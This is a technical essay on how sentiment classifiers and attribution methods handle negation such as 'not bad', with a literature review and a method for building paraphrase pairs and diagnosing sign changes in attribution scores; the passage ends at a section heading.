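High accuracy on ordinary reviews can't replace this test, even if many of the reviews contain "not". Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal (2019), in *Sentiment analysis is not solved!*, trained four kinds of classifier on six English datasets and collected the sentences that all four got wrong. Among sentences with negators, the words that carried the sentiment lay outside the negator's scope in 80% of those classified correctly, but in only 25% of those misclassified. Barnes and colleagues suggest that sentiment classifiers learn to ignore most negators.

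When most negators don't reverse polarity, a model can do well by ignoring them. Accuracy on sentences with a negator can then mostly measure how well the model reads the rest of the sentence. The classifiers in this comparison are old (the best was BERT, from 2018), but this measurement problem would affect a newer model just as much.

The same comparison helps in choosing which pairs to write. The negator stood an average of 2.7 words from the sentiment word in the misclassified sentences and 2.5 words in the others, so distance probably didn't cause the errors. No negator stood out as harder than the rest. Negators that apply to a whole clause, as in "I don't think it is a particularly interesting film", made up 8% of the errors and 3% of the successes. A random sample of reviews would contain few of them, so it is better to write some on purpose.

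Training data seems to matter too. When Barnes and colleagues trained BERT on 155,019 labelled phrases from film reviews instead of 8,544 whole sentences, its accuracy on the difficult sentences with negation rose from 23.9% to 38.6%. A model can learn directly from phrase labels that "not bad" and "bad" differ. But the comparison is biased towards the phrase-trained model, since every film-review sentence in the difficult set was included partly because the sentence-trained BERT had got it wrong.

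### Models that add instead of reversing

The adding model in the table has real counterparts. In *Unraveling Feature Extraction Mechanisms in Neural Networks*, Sun, Li and Lu (2023) analysed mathematically what simple text classifiers learn during training. One was a convolutional network, which slides a window over the text to score a few neighbouring words at a time. They found that, in very wide networks with suitable starting weights, a window's score depends mainly on a weighted sum of what the network has learned about each word separately, although a window could in principle treat "not bad" as a unit. What the network learns about a word depends on how often the word occurs with each label.

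In the training data, "not" occurred 2,086 times in negative examples and 813 times in positive ones, so the network gives it a negative score. Adding that score to a positive adjective's score correctly weakens or reverses it, but adding it to a negative adjective's score makes the total more negative, when negation should make it less negative.

Sun and colleagues checked this on networks of ordinary size, trained on about 99,000 labelled phrases from film reviews. They put "not" in front of adjectives with a clear polarity. In the convolutional network, "not" lowered the scores of both positive and negative adjectives. The same happened in a simple self-attention model, which builds its output from weighted averages of word representations, and in a single-layer Transformer.

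They also removed the negator from 65 real phrases that began with "not", "never" or "hardly", 17 of which were positive. The self-attention model's score went up every time, so the deletion effect was negative even for the positive phrases, where the negator should have raised the score.

The models' overall accuracy would not have revealed this. On the test sentences, the convolutional network was 79.2% accurate and the self-attention model 80.3%. Another model, in which each word multiplies the representation of the next word, did raise the scores of negative adjectives after "not". It was 81.3% accurate, so learning to reverse "bad" added one or two percentage points at most.

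These results don't necessarily apply to every network with attention or convolutions. The mathematics assumes infinite width, the experiments used small models trained from scratch, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that full Transformers are harder to analyse. BERT, which has many layers and extensive pretraining, classifies many "not bad" sentences correctly, as the next experiment shows.

An additive model would also respond to paraphrases differently from the examples in the previous section. "Not" would have the same negative attribution in every sentence, so replacing "bad" with "poor" could never change its sign. Replacing "not" with "by no means" could change the negator's sign, but only if training had given the two negators scores with opposite signs. For instance, if "by no means" had occurred mostly in favourable reviews, its attribution would be positive even in "by no means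 good".

### Models that reverse in the wrong place

A model can classify both "not good" and "not bad" correctly and still misjudge what the negation applies to. In *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models*, Lu and Datta (2022) looked for this weakness by scoring a word's position separately from its presence.

Ordinary Shapley values are computed by adding the words of a text one at a time, with each word always in its original place. Lu and Datta treat positions as players too, so a text of n words has 2n players, one for each word and one for each word's position. A mask token replaces any word that hasn't been added yet. If a position hasn't been added, the word or mask that belongs there can go in any open place. For example, if all the words of "a b c d" but only the first two positions have been added, the model receives either "a b c d" or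 "a b d c". The usual Shapley formula gives each word one score for being present and another for being where it is. In a model that ignores word order, all the position scores are zero.

They first tried the method on artificial sequences of symbols, where they knew the right answer. They trained one set of networks to detect a repeated symbol at the start of a sequence, another to detect any two identical neighbours, and a third to detect any repetition at all. For a sequence such as 1 1 2 3 4 5 6 7, ordinary Shapley values were the same for all three tasks, although word order matters in the first two and not in the third. The new scores differed between the tasks, and their correlation with the right answer was 0.97 for one type of network and 0.96 for another, compared with 0.76 for ordinary Shapley values.

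Lu and Datta tested four sentiment classifiers based on pretrained language models (DistilBERT, BERT, RoBERTa and StructBERT), all further trained on film reviews. They used 3,072 sentences built from a template, such as "The movie is not good." Half contained a negator ("not", "never", "not that" or "never that"), and the other half had an adverb such as "very" or nothing in its place. DistilBERT got 99% of the negated sentences right, and every other result was 100%. This rules out the possibility that the models simply add up the effects of individual words, at least for the words tested. The test is narrow, though, because the template uses only three positive and three negative adjectives.

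The position scores, unlike the accuracy figures, showed a difference between "not bad" and "not good". In "not bad", the positions of "not" and "bad" mattered a good deal in all four models, which suggests that "not" has to come before "bad" to reverse it. In "not good", position mattered less, and in DistilBERT and BERT it hardly mattered at all. Lu and Datta infer that "not" carries negative polarity of its own. If "not" already lowers the score, a model can classify "not good" as negative without tracking word order. But both words in "not bad" lower the score, so to classify the phrase correctly, the model has to track which word applies to which.

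The inference is plausible, and the count by Sun and colleagues supports it, since both studies used film reviews from the same collection. But small position scores alone don't prove it. A model would also have small position scores if it had learned to treat "not" and "good" as a negative combination in any order, even if "not" by itself were neutral. Measuring the effect of "not" on its own would help decide between the two accounts and takes only two runs of the classifier.

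Lu and Datta then used the position scores to predict where the models would fail. They took the sentences without negators and added one of five endings that they considered neutral, such as "not gonna lie" or "never as expected". This produced sentences like "The movie is good not gonna lie", where "not" comes directly after the adjective and reverses nothing. The accuracy on positive sentences was as follows:

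| Positive sentences | DistilBERT | BERT | RoBERTa | StructBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ending | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ending without a comma | 85% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Ending after a comma | 96% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Phrase moved to the start | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The models seem to have treated "good not" as if it were "not good". If the negative polarity of "not" had caused the drop to 85%, adding a comma or moving the phrase to the start shouldn't have made much difference. The results for negative sentences also support this reading. Without the comma, BERT's accuracy on them fell to 91% and DistilBERT's to 96%. A purely negative "not" would have made "The movie is bad" more negative, so it can't explain why some of these sentences were classified as positive.

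Some of the endings are arguably not neutral. A film that is "good not as expected" may have disappointed somebody, so a positive label is debatable. This can't explain most of the drop, because the same endings caused little drop after a comma. Leaving out the comma also makes the sentences less grammatical, but people often write this way in online reviews.

DistilBERT dates from 2019 and BERT from 2018. RoBERTa and StructBERT are nearly as old, but they had no such trouble with the positive sentences. The experiment is therefore outdated as evidence about current models. It is still a good reason to include negators that don't reverse the sentiment, because the plain template did not reveal the problem.

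### Reacting to "not" without changing the answer

Much larger language models can now classify sentiment from a written instruction, without special training. Research in 2026 has examined how some of them process "not" internally. It has mostly used factual questions, so it provides only indirect evidence about how these models handle negation when classifying sentiment.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, tested six open-weight models on 648 pairs of prompts. Each pair had a negated prompt, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and a plain version without the negator, each with a different right answer. The models preferred the right answer on 92% to 97% of the plain prompts but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. For example, a model might complete "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird".

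With two possible answers, this result could come from guessing or from failing to notice "not", so Zhou and colleagues also measured sensitivity, the share of pairs in which the negator shifted the model's preference towards the right answer, whether or not that answer came out ahead. Sensitivity was between 95% and 98%. The models nearly always shifted in the right direction, but about half the time the shift was too small to produce the right answer. This is the same distinction between direction and verdict as in the minimal pairs.

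Part of the cause seems to be that some attention heads, the components that move information between words, promote whatever usually goes with the topic in the later layers. When Zhou and colleagues disabled attention from a chosen layer onwards, accuracy on the negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%. They picked the best layer for each model after seeing the results, so these figures are somewhat optimistic.

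Zhou and colleagues also asked how a model reaches its correct answers. It might suppress Y, so that "not gas" makes "gas" and related words less likely. Or it might construct a representation of "not Y", so that "not gas" directly promotes "solid". They found signs of both in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They translated the output of the middle attention layers into words, and another language model judged whether those words were related to "not Y" or to Y. The layers promoted something related to "not Y" in more than 80% of the examples and suppressed something related to Y in more than 30%. The criterion is lenient, because one related word among the top ten in any of several layers was enough. The difference is still large, and they conclude that construction contributes more than suppression.

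If a sentiment model works like this, it gives "not bad" a meaning that belongs to neither word, so an explanation that assigns one number to each word can't represent it. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues note that "not" in their prompts gives no information by itself about which answer is right, because it can apply to any concept.

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, tested newer models and gave a somewhat different account. They inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into factual, reasoning and image questions and checked whether the answer changed. Depending on the model, 37% to 71% of originally correct answers stayed the same. For example, a model might still answer "Madrid" when asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%. Some of this may be due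 to the questions, since people rarely ask what isn't the capital of Spain, and a model could treat the "not" as a mistake. But Yoon and colleagues checked that the questions were grammatical and unambiguous, and treating "not" as a mistake wouldn't explain why the models repeated their answers more often when they were more confident in them originally.

Researchers compared successes and failures in Gemma 3-12B to find out what goes wrong. One of the attention heads that retrieve the original answer normally puts more than a third of its attention on words such as "Spain". When the model handled the negation correctly, that share fell from 36.3% to 8.6%. When it failed, the share fell only from 38.1% to 17.2%. In the failures, the correction was present but too weak to change the answer. Doubling the effect of the negation on a selected group of neurons changed the answer in about 41% of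 the failures, which supports this reading.

In both accounts, models register "not", but other parts of the computation can override it. The accounts differ on how models reach a correct answer. Yoon and colleagues found no sign that the models compute what to exclude. Instead, the models weaken the original answer and promote a default answer from the same category, such as "Paris" for capitals, which causes problems when the default is the answer to be excluded. The type of question may explain some of the disagreement, since "not a gas" leaves few alternatives, while "not the capital of Spain" leaves thousands of cities. "Not bad" is probably more like "not a gas", because "bad" has an obvious opposite, but neither group tested that.

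If the October account carries over to sentiment, strong adjectives are the risky cases. Suppose that "not" raises the score of any negative adjective by 3. It takes "bad" from −2 to +1 but "horrible" only from −5 to −2. Both scores move in the right direction, but only the first becomes positive. A set of pairs should therefore include strong and mild adjectives, though people may also consider "not horrible" faint praise. Training can reduce the weakness. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3-12B to make larger corrections when it was more confident, and the share of answers that changed under negation rose from 58% to 97% on the kind of question used in training and from 47% to 85% on others.

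### Recent models on sentiment

Few studies directly test how recent models handle negation in sentiment classification. The most useful is *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025), which made small changes to test sentences for several tasks and measured how much each kind of change affected a model. For sentiment, it used sentences from film reviews. The negations included "not", "none" and "seldom", words with built-in negation such as "fearless", and double negatives such as "not unafraid". GPT-4o wrote the new versions. Human annotators then labelled them without seeing the old labels, and the researchers discarded any sentence that an annotator considered neutral.

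The measure is the share of sentences for which the model is right about one version and wrong about the other. For negation, it was 16.7% for GPT-5, 17.7% for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 and 22.9% for a fine-tuned BERT. Each test had about a hundred sentences, so the margins of error are wide (10.5% to 25.4% for GPT-5), and the figures don't establish that the newer models are better at this than BERT.

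The results show that negation is unusually hard. GPT-5's figure averaged only 3.6% across all kinds of change, and changing punctuation affected 1% of its answers, so random variation can't account for much of its 16.7% for negation. Across the eight models, negation had the highest figure of any change, at 19.1%, ahead of adding a word or phrase with its own sentiment, at 14.1%.

The figure also counts cases in which a model got the original wrong and the negated version right, so it isn't an error rate for negated sentences. Otmakhova and colleagues argue that these cases should count because such a model still depends on how the text is worded. A bigger limitation here is that the results don't separate positive adjectives from negative ones, or "not" from words like "fearless". A model that added a fixed negative score for "not" could get the same figure as one that reacted correctly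 but too weakly. GPT-5's successors may do better.

None of this replaces a test of the classifier at hand. If the classifier is a language model that returns only a label, the test won't show which way "not" moved the prediction, and a shift too small to change the label will look the same as no response to "not". The probabilities of "positive" and "negative" are therefore worth getting if the model makes them available.

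## Writing paraphrases that keep the sentiment and change the negation

Comparing a sentence with its paraphrase is fair only if both express the same sentiment equally strongly. If the paraphrase is weaker praise, the negator's score can legitimately differ, so a change in its sign doesn't show that the explanation is wrong. There are five main ways to reword "The film is not bad". In the table, tokens are the pieces into which a model splits its input.

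| Rewording | Example | Negator's tokens | Scope | Negator left to compare? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraction | The film isn't bad | "n't", or fragments of "isn't" | unchanged | yes |
| Another negator and adjective | The film is by no means poor | three or more | unchanged | yes, as one unit |
| Negator in a higher clause | I don't think the film is bad | "n't", some way from "bad" | now includes "think" | yes, with care |
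| Negative prefix or suffix | The film is unobjectionable | part of a word | the rest of the word | sometimes |
| No negation | The film is decent | none | none | no |

A contraction changes the meaning least, but it can still distort the comparison. Some models split "isn't" into "is" and "n't", while others split it into "isn", an apostrophe and "t". In the second case no token corresponds to the negator, because "isn" contains the verb and part of the negation. It is safer to score "is not" and "isn't" as whole units. The evidence that people hear no difference in sentiment is indirect. *An Empirical Study on the Effect of Negation Words on Sentiment* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2014) merged "isn't" and "is not" before measuring anything, so its figures can't show whether the two differ.

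"By no means poor" changes both the negator and the adjective. Adding "by no means bad" and "not poor" can show whether a sign change comes from the negator, the adjective or, as in the invented scores for this phrase, only the two together. Negators also differ in strength. Kiritchenko and Mohammad found that "will not be" lowered the ratings of positive words by an average of 1.066, and "never" by only 0.650. Part of the gap comes from the idiom "never better", which is praise. Without it, the average for "never" would be about 0.79. For negative words, which matter more here, the averages ranged from 0.735 for "not" to 0.878 for "will not". They give no figure for "by no means", which sounds more emphatic than "not".

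In "I don't think the film is bad", the negator applies to "think". Taken literally, the sentence means only that the writer lacks the opinion that the film is bad, which is also true of someone who has never seen it. Most readers will understand that the writer thinks the film is not bad, but the wording is softer. *I won't lie, it wasn't amazing* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2017) uses "I don't think that dress looks phenomenal on you" as an example of a polite substitute for "It looks terrible". The rewording also adds "I think", which may itself affect the model's score. "I think the film is not bad" is a good control because it includes the extra words but keeps the negator next to "bad".

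"The film is decent" has no negator, so there is no sign to compare, but it is a useful check on the verdict. If the model rates "decent" as clearly positive and "not bad" as clearly negative, the problem is more likely to be how the model handles negation.

It isn't always obvious whether a rewording has removed the negation. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues, 2025) separates operators such as "not" and "un-" from words that are negative by meaning, such as "lack", "avoid" and "fail", and from pairs of opposites, such as "slow" and "fast". *Paraphrasing in Affirmative Terms Improves Negation Understanding* (Rezaei and Blanco, 2024) treats "failed to retain them" as a paraphrase of "were unable to retain them" that contains no negation, but the taxonomy counts "failed" as a negation. Similarly, "The film avoids the usual faults"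 contains no "not", but "avoids" has a similar effect.

Anyone who builds a set of paraphrases should therefore fix a list of negators first. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) has one of the longest recent lists, with 167 words that have a negative prefix or suffix, 36 other single words and 11 longer phrases. Sorting them took more than matching letters, because "absence" and "atypical" are both negations that start with "a", but the "a" is a prefix only in "atypical". "Attention" also starts with "a" but isn't a negation. Tan and Blanco also match the longest phrase first, so that "no longer" counts as one negator and not as "no".

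### Negative prefixes and suffixes

English has no word "unbad", so this rewording needs a different root, as in "unobjectionable" or "painless". Another option is to keep "not" and put the prefix on the adjective, as in "The film is not unpleasant". Of the two negators in this sentence, the one to compare is "not", whose scope is "unpleasant". The two don't cancel out, since a person who is "not unhappy" is probably not entirely happy, as Tessler and Franke (2020) remark. "Not unpleasant" is therefore a poor paraphrase of "pleasant", but it may be a fair one of "not bad".

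You can compare a prefix with "not" only if the prefix has its own token, and often it doesn't. Language models split uncommon words into pieces based on how often letters occur together, without regard to grammar. Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting subword tokenization*, checked how several models split 2,089 English words with a negative prefix or suffix. T5 did best, separating the prefix or suffix in 75% of the words, compared with 67% for GPT-4 and 52% for BERT. In most of the failures, the prefix or suffix was inside a longer piece. For example, "illogical" can begin with the piece "ill", and "irregular" with "irre".

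When a tokenizer doesn't separate a negating prefix from the rest of the word, no attribution belongs to the negation alone, and adding up the attributions of the word's pieces gives a score for the whole word. Truong and colleagues found that adding a hyphen, as in "un-intended", raised the share of correct splits for Llama-2 from 66% to 98%. But the hyphenated word is a different input, so an explanation of it may not apply to the original.

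Bad splitting seems to harm the explanation more than the model. With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 recognised 89% of the negated words as negated, and Truong and colleagues found no significant correlation between correct splitting and correct answers. Newer models may split words differently from these older ones, but checking how the classifier splits the words in question takes a few seconds.

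Models have more trouble with the sentiment of these words. Llama-2 and Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, labelled too many neutral words with negative affixes as negative. On film reviews, the three models tested were more accurate on negative sentences containing such words than on positive ones. Rewriting "uninteresting" as "not interesting" lowered accuracy slightly, and Truong and colleagues take this as a sign that the prefix is the stronger cue for negative sentiment. A paraphrase of "not bad" needs a less typical kind of word, such as "fearless", in which the affix makes a negative root favourable. Words of this kind made up 8% of the cases in which GPT-4 failed to detect a negation. An unexpected score for "painless" may therefore reflect what the model learned about "-less" more than how it handles "not bad".

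### Why many apparent paraphrases fail

"Not bad" covers much of the middle ground between "good" and "bad", so the obvious paraphrase, "good", is wrong. Zhu and colleagues point out that "not tall" doesn't always mean "short" either, although "not alive" does mean "dead".

Negation also affects positive and negative words differently. According to Mohammad's survey, *Sentiment Analysis*, negators tend to make positive words negative, while negated negative words only become less negative. The survey bases the second claim on work by Zhu and colleagues, who studied 2,261 negated phrases from film reviews, rated by people. They found that four of the five most frequent negators shifted positive and negative phrases by significantly different amounts.

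Kiritchenko and Mohammad found the same asymmetry in a milder form. Across all their negators, the average shift was −0.926 for positive words and +0.791 for negative ones. "Good" is rated about +0.56 on their scale from −1 to 1. If an equally strong negative word were rated −0.56, these averages would put "not good" at about −0.37 and the negated negative word at about +0.23. That would make "not bad" mildly positive, whereas the survey would place it at or below neutral. The kind of text may explain the difference, since one study used phrases from reviews and the other used short phrases without context. In both cases, "not bad" is much weaker as praise than "not good" is as criticism, and a paraphrase has to preserve that difference in strength.

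The reading also depends on who is speaking. In *Speakers Use Indirect Language to Pursue Their Own Goals*, Gotzner and Scontras (2026) build on findings that people take "not happy" to mean "sad" but "not sad" to mean something in between. They recruited 60 people for each of three experiments and asked them to rate, on a seven-point scale, what a speaker meant by such remarks. In one experiment, the asymmetry appeared for a speaker who tended to deny having implied anything, though this effect was barely distinguishable from zero, and it did not appear for a speaker who stood by the implication. This is still a good reason to show judges the paraphrase inside its review, because "not bad" may mean less from a grudging reviewer than from a blunt one.

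Replacing "bad" in "not bad" with a stronger word makes the praise fainter. Every film that is not bad is also not terrible, but a film can be bad without being terrible. In *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020) asked 51 people which phrases fitted ratings from zero to three hearts. "Good" fitted two or three hearts. "Not terrible" fitted those too and, to some extent, one heart. By the same logic, a milder word than "bad" makes the praise stronger, so "not poor" could be slightly warmer than "not bad", and "by no means poor" warmer still. "By no means poor" may well fail as a paraphrase of "not bad", even though it looks like a close match.

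### Four checks, in order

The first two checks involve only the sentences, so a paraphrase that passes them can be used with any classifier, while the other two are specific to one classifier. Running the classifier checks first would take less work but favour paraphrases that fit the model's mistakes. For example, "not terrible" and "not bad" would pass as a pair if the model didn't distinguish them.

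People other than the writer should judge whether the two sentences are equally favourable. Asking them to rate each sentence with a number works badly because people use scales inconsistently. An alternative is best–worst scaling, in which each person sees four phrases and picks the most positive and the least positive. These two choices settle five of the six possible comparisons. A phrase's score is the percentage of times people picked it as most positive minus the percentage of times they picked it as least positive. Kiritchenko and Mohammad used twice as many sets of four as they had phrases, with ten people per set. When they split the responses in half, the scores from the two halves correlated at 0.98.

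The same design for 100 candidate phrases would need 2,000 responses. Each phrase would get about 80, giving a margin of error of about 0.1 by a rough calculation. People can notice a difference of 0.07, so the method will weed out bad candidates but can't prove that two phrases are equal. For the few pairs that matter most, it is better to ask more people to compare the two sentences directly.

In a smaller test by Yoon and colleagues (2017), 25 participants saw a speaker's real opinion of a performance, shown as one to five hearts, and answered whether the speaker thought the performance, for example, "wasn't bad". Two phrases are good paraphrases if people accept them at the same numbers of hearts. Each participant answered 50 questions, one for each combination of ten phrases and five heart levels. Each combination therefore got only 25 answers, which is enough to detect large differences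 but not small ones.

Average ratings also hide disagreement, since two phrases can have the same average when most people find one neutral but are split over whether the other is positive or negative. Zuanazzi and colleagues found that ratings varied significantly more for negated phrases than for plain ones, and found the same in a second group of 55 people. Using another language model to rate the phrases costs almost nothing, but it may have the same trouble with negation as the classifier.

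To check that the scope is unchanged, someone who knows a little grammar marks the words that the negator applies to in each sentence, which takes about a minute per pair. "Not all of the film is bad" fails because it allows for some bad parts. The sentence with "I don't think" also fails if the rule is strict. It can stay in the set if the judges understand it as an opinion about the film, but its results should be kept separate. This check doesn't measure strength, so "not bad" and "not terrible" pass.

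CondaQA, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages with negation, shows why scope needs a separate check. Crowdworkers edited each passage in three ways. A paraphrase edit reworded the negation, a scope edit changed what it applied to, and an affirmative edit removed it. Scope edits changed the answers to some questions but not others. Similarly, a classifier can give two sentences the same label even though their negators apply to different things.

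Checking that both sentences get the **same predicted class** takes one classifier run per sentence. The test is coarse, since probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 count as the same class but 0.49 and 0.51 do not. It also discards evidence about the model. If people judge two sentences to have the same sentiment but the classifier labels them differently, the pair can't be used to compare explanations, but it does show a weakness in the model, so the results should include the number of pairs rejected by this test.

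**Similar score.** The same run provides the score, so this check needs no extra computation. Scores should be compared in log-odds, with a tolerance fixed before anyone looks at the attributions. Harmless changes can help to set the tolerance. If replacing "film" with "movie" moves the log-odds by 0.3, a difference of 0.2 between paraphrases means little. Equal scores can still come from very different scores for the parts of each phrase, which the comparison of attributions is meant to show.

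### Producing the candidates

Hand-written templates are the safest way to contract "not" or swap one negator for another because they keep everything else constant, although the sentences can sound stiff. Rules can extend the templates to real reviews. Rezaei and Blanco (2025), in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, wrote rules that add or remove "not", "n't" and "never", and 96 of the 100 results they inspected were correct. The rules cover only statements with a single negator on the main verb.

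These rules reverse a sentence's meaning, so they don't produce paraphrases, but they are useful for making the version without the negator that the deletion effect requires. Deleting only "not" from "The film does not have any flaws" leaves the ungrammatical "The film does have any flaws". The rules also repair the verb and change "any" to "some", which gives "The film has some flaws".

Synonym substitution replaces the adjective and leaves the negator and its scope alone, and researchers have also used it to test whether explanations are stable. Programs often choose synonyms by looking for words with similar embeddings, but *Sentiment Analysis* warns that opposites tend to occur together in text and so have similar embeddings too. A program could replace "bad" with "good", or with "terrible", which is closer in meaning, but "not terrible" is fainter praise than "not bad". A list of adjectives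 rated by people, such as Kiritchenko and Mohammad's, is a better source of synonyms.

Language models write the most natural sentences but are harder to control. In their 2024 work, Rezaei and Blanco tried to reword negated sentences without negation and inspected 100 results from each of three methods. All of them used versions of T5:

| Method | Still contained negation | Kept the meaning |
|---|---|---|
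| Model trained to remove negation | 23% | 64% |
| First of five paraphrases without negation | 46% | 83% |
| First paraphrase, whatever it contained | 60% | 90% |

Methods that removed the negation more reliably also changed the meaning more often. Some rewordings dropped the negated part, so that "the unpopular central government" became "the central government". This would be a serious error in a sentiment test, since "unpopular" may be the only word with any sentiment.

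In the last row, 40% of the ordinary paraphrases had the opposite problem. They kept no negator, so they can't be used to compare negators. People also drop negators when they paraphrase. In CondaQA, 40.5% of the crowdworkers' paraphrase edits contained no negation, although nobody had told them to avoid it. Instructions to a person or a model should therefore state that the new sentence must contain a negator, and preferably which one.

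Larger models don't necessarily follow such instructions. When Rezaei and Blanco asked Llama-2 and GPT-4 to add or remove a negation and change nothing else, the models kept making other changes that preserved the original meaning. Rezaei and Blanco suspect that the models tended to avoid contradicting facts from Wikipedia, which would matter less for opinions about films. Petcu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write texts with specified kinds of negation, and two people checked 5% of them. Their scores for whether the negation was present were 83% and 88%, on a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Current models are probably better at this, but the sentiment of a fluent sentence can still be too strong or too weak, and only the check on strength will detect that.

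## Comparing the scores and finding the cause of a sign change

Once the paraphrases have passed these checks, we can count how often the negator's attribution changes sign between a sentence and its paraphrase. The count doesn't show whether the explanation or the classifier is at fault, so we then need to find the cause of each change.

### Counting sign changes

Both sentences of a pair need the same classifier, the same attribution method and the same settings, including the filler for missing words.

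When a negator has several tokens, its score is the sum of the token scores. If "by", "no" and "means" get −0.4, −0.9 and +0.2, then "by no means" gets −1.1. Summing suits integrated gradients, but with SHAP, LIME or deletion the token scores may not add up to the score of the whole phrase, so it is better to score the phrase as one unit.

The next step is to match each negator with the one in the paraphrase that applies to the same thing, regardless of position. For example, "The film is not bad, though it never surprises" might become "Though it never surprises, the film is by no means bad". Here "not" should be compared with "by no means", even though "never" now comes first.

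Many studies skip the matching and correlate all the word scores in the two sentences, which can hide a change in the sign of "not". Suppose the five words of "The film is not bad" score 0, 0.1, 0, 0.2 and 1.0, and those of "The film is not poor" score 0, 0.1, 0, −0.2 and 1.2. The scores look very stable, with a correlation of 0.94, even though "not" has changed sign.

Some of the changes will be noise. LIME and KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that estimates Shapley values from a random sample of incomplete inputs, give slightly different scores each time they run. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) compares this noise with the effect of rounding people's ages in a classifier that predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year. Patel rounded the ages into groups in six different ways and measured how far the attribution for age moved. Patel also reran each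 method on the unrounded ages with different random seeds to measure the noise. The change in KernelSHAP's scores exceeded the noise for all six groupings, but the change in LIME's raw scores did so for only two. Without the reruns, LIME's changes for the other four groupings would have looked like effects of rounding.

A similar rule works for negators. An analyst can explain each sentence ten times, average the negator's scores, and record the differences between all 45 pairs of runs. If 95% of the differences are below 0.15, an average between −0.15 and +0.15 has no reliable sign. The rule is cautious because an average of ten runs varies less than a single run. Patel was able to use the same random numbers for both versions of a case, so that KernelSHAP sampled the same combinations of features each time. This usually isn't possible with paraphrases because they differ in length from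 the original, so each sentence needs its own reruns.

Deletion and integrated gradients involve no random sampling, so rerunning them gives the same scores. For integrated gradients, you can use the error from approximating the integral as the threshold instead.

The sign-change rate is then

sign-change rate = pairs in which the negator's score changes sign / pairs in which both scores exceed the noise

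Here is an invented case:

| Stage | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| People judge the two sentences equivalent | 200 |
| The classifier gives both the same class | 180 |
| Both of the negator's scores exceed the noise | 150 |
| The negator's score changes sign | 30 |

The rate is 30/150, or 20%. With 150 pairs, the margin of error runs from about 14% to 27%, and it is wider if many pairs share an adjective or a negator. The rate also leaves out 30 pairs whose scores were too noisy to classify. If more runs showed that all of them change sign, the rate would be 60/180, or 33%, and if none did, it would be 30/180, or 17%. Any report of the rate should therefore include the whole table.

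Replacing "film" with "movie" in the same sentences, a change unrelated to negation, gives a useful baseline for the 20%. If that baseline is 15%, the method is unstable in general, and rewording the negation adds little to the instability.

### Finding the cause

The order of the checks matters because noise or a changed verdict can look like a fault in the attribution method.

If the negator's sign differs from run to run, the cause is sampling noise, and the remedy is a larger sample. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) used KernelSHAP to explain a single neural network 20 times on a dataset of tumour measurements. With 50 background examples to stand in for missing values, the order of importance was unstable for 11% of feature pairs, compared with 4% with 200 examples.

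In the invented case, the model put the two sentences of 20 pairs in different classes. These pairs are not evidence against the attribution method, because either the paraphrase changed the sentiment or the model reacted to wording that shouldn't matter. If a second group of people also finds the sentences equivalent, the model is the more likely cause.

For each of the 30 sign changes, the next check is to remove the negator from both sentences and see which way the model's score moves. This movement is the deletion effect. It should be measured with several fillers in the negator's place, such as nothing, a mask token and a fairly neutral word like "indeed". If the direction depends on the filler, the pair stays undecided. Suppose that never happens here, and that the deletion effect changes sign between the two sentences in 12 of the 30 pairs but not in the other 18.

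Two invented paraphrases of "not bad" show the difference. The scores are in log-odds, the empty input scores 0, and the whole phrase scores +1 in every row.

| Phrase | Score of adjective alone | Own effect of negator | Deletion effect of negator | Shapley value of negator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not bad" | −2 | −1 | +3 | +1 |
| "by no means poor" | −1 | −2.5 | +2 | −0.25 |
| "by no means shabby" | +1.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

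The last row describes a hypothetical model that learned to treat "shabby" as praise because the word appeared mostly in "not too shabby" in its training data. Removing "by no means" from "by no means shabby" raises this model's score, so the negative attribution is accurate. The sign change reveals that the model reaches a sensible verdict in an odd way. In the 12 pairs where the deletion effect changes sign, the model likewise uses the negator differently in the two sentences, and the attribution may be right both times.

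The attribution score may also have the wrong sign in both sentences. If the score and the deletion effect both change sign, their signs either match in both sentences or differ in both. Each of the 12 pairs therefore needs another check to see whether the score is positive where the deletion effect is positive.

Removing the negator lowers the score in "by no means poor", just as it does in "not bad", but the attribution changes sign. The same happens in all 18 remaining pairs: the deletion effect keeps its sign and the attribution doesn't, so the two must have opposite signs in exactly one of the sentences. The possible causes are the method's baseline and its averaging, which can be told apart by running the method again with a different filler or baseline. If the sign change disappears, the filler was probably responsible. If it persists, the next step is to measure the negator's effect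 on its own. For "by no means poor", that effect is −2.5 and the deletion effect is +2. Their average is exactly the −0.25 that SHAP reported, so the averaging explains the sign.

The 120 pairs without a sign change need the deletion test as well. If the deletion effect changes sign and the attribution doesn't, the attribution has the wrong sign in one of the two sentences, but the sign-change rate doesn't include this error.

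Of the 150 usable pairs, 12 (8%) point to the model as the cause of the sign change and 18 (12%) point to the method. The method's share of these 30 cases is 60%, but with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from 42% to 75%. That isn't enough to conclude that the method is the more common cause.

### Is the deletion effect a fair judge?

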